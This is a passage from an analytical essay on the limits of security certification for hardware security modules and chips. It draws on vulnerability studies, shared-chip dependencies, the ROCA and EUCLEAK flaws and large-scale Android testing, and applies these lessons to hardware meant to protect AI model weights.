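Products certified under stricter requirements had slightly fewer vulnerabilities, and those vulnerabilities were less severe on average. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, the correlations with the number of vulnerabilities were no stronger than −0.08. For average severity, six of the nine requirements studied had correlations between −0.24 and −0.35, including those for independent testing and vulnerability analysis. This relationship seems modest, though Janovsky and colleagues call it strong. It does not prove that testing caused the difference, since the products vendors submit to strict evaluation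 may already be simpler or better made.

The study is least informative about the devices most similar to HSMs. Smart cards account for about a third of all certificates, but the database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities that matched them, ROCA and a flaw in an NXP chip used in Google's Titan security key. The study concluded that the smart card industry does not report flaws mainly through the database, and left smart cards out of the analysis. The analysis also did not cover FIPS 140 certificates, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for HSMs.

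One study examined 25 updates in which vendors had dealt with vulnerabilities after certification. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to make sure it stayed off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that were public before the product's original certificate. Several argued that a vulnerability was outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons in a report that the public cannot read.

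A second study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), mapped which certified products depend on others. By November 2023, 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates relied on ten components, all of them chips. The most widely used chip, on which 77 other products depended directly or indirectly, contained the library with the ROCA flaw. The paper's summary makes a similar claim about all certified products, but the ten components affect 196 others out of 5,394, so the claim holds only for smart cards. The software that sorted the references was wrong about one time in ten, and the estimate of how far a flaw would spread leaves out the largest group of connected products, which has 707 members.

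This concentration weakens a precaution in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, which is to buy the two encryptors on each link from different suppliers. If both suppliers bought their security chip from the same company, one flaw might still expose the traffic. A developer should ask each supplier which chip and cryptographic library its encryptors use. The same question is worth asking about the HSMs that hold the master key, because a list of affected parts would have saved Estonia weeks or months in 2017.

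### What certification still achieves

None of the five teams needed to drill through a tamper-responding enclosure. Four of the attacks worked through software, timing or the keys themselves, and Roche recorded signals from outside the chip's package. Researchers rarely report physically extracting secrets from modules with the highest ratings, and the FIPS Level 4 devices mentioned earlier have no public break. The enclosure requirements seem to work well against attackers who publish their results, but an intelligence agency that had defeated an enclosure would have good reason to keep it secret.

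Testing also removes faults that the public never hears about. In one of Patel's examples, a vendor claims that its product supports 12 encryption options, but the evaluator finds nine. In another, a device accepts a certificate chain the evaluator has deliberately broken. The vendor then has to correct the product or the claim before the product can be certified. Laboratories have to keep their clients' results confidential, so outsiders can't count these corrections and compare their number with the number of failures.

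The five cases are a reason to assume that a certified HSM may still have a serious flaw, and to plan how to replace the device quickly. They don't justify buying uncertified equipment, which may have the same flaws and others that a laboratory would have caught.

### Why researchers could find these flaws

Almost anyone can buy a USB drive, a smart card, a PC or a YubiKey. After attacking the YubiKey, Roche ordered an Infineon TPM test kit from an electronics retailer on 15 May 2024, and told Infineon on 30 May that the TPM was affected too. Other teams could then check the work, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a project by the security company NCC Group to reproduce it.

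Roche also needed a device he could control, so he worked out how Infineon's code behaved on a smart card that let him load his own programs, then applied what he learned to the YubiKey. He and a colleague had taken a similar approach to the Titan security key, after public certification reports helped them find cards based on related chips.

Outsiders knew much less about devices that were harder to access, such as passports. Passports may have contained the same library, and Roche wrote that they were potentially at risk, but that a small company cannot easily attack government documents, even as a demonstration.

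In *DROIDCCT*, Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues (2026) used Google's access to Android to run brief cryptographic tests on about 600 million devices in two months of 2024. Some devices produced weak RSA keys because of a fault that Google had already fixed, and the chip maker Unisoc confirmed a flaw in how its latest protected firmware generated signatures. Most of the devices lacked the separate certified chip that Android can also use, so the results are limited evidence about certification. But they show that testing a very large number of devices can reveal faults that a laboratory might miss in a handful of samples. The tests could not examine private keys or measure time precisely, so they would have missed many flaws like EUCLEAK.

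AI does not yet appear to have found any of the publicly reported flaws in HSMs or certified security chips. *Chai* (2026) describes AI agents that look for misuse of cryptography, and similar tools should help wherever they can read the code. HSM makers usually keep their firmware secret, so vendors and evaluation laboratories are better placed than outsiders to use these tools. Certification schemes could reasonably expect both to run them on the source code before each evaluation, particularly on old libraries that have already passed many evaluations.

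Hardware that protects model weights may never reach independent researchers. If a manufacturer made secure weight modules for only five AI developers, no retailer would stock them, and each developer would probably sign a contract forbidding publication. A flaw like EUCLEAK could then go undiscovered for the product's whole life, unless a well-funded attacker obtained a module and found it. The absence of published attacks on such a device would be very weak evidence that it was secure.

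The manufacturer could solve much of this by giving samples to independent teams. The samples should run a small public model, so that researchers can recognise its weights if they leak. Roche had a similar advantage in working with a card he could program. Twenty samples at $40,000 each, the accelerator price assumed earlier, would cost $800,000, which is little compared with the cost of developing the module. Researchers would need the right to publish after a fixed period, or this would be another confidential evaluation.

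Samples could also end up with an attacker, and a published flaw is dangerous if nobody can repair the devices already in use. But a state that wanted a sample could probably get one anyway. With only five customers, the manufacturer could warn them all in an afternoon and replace the affected modules before anyone published the flaw. Infineon could not have done this for the owners of its chips.
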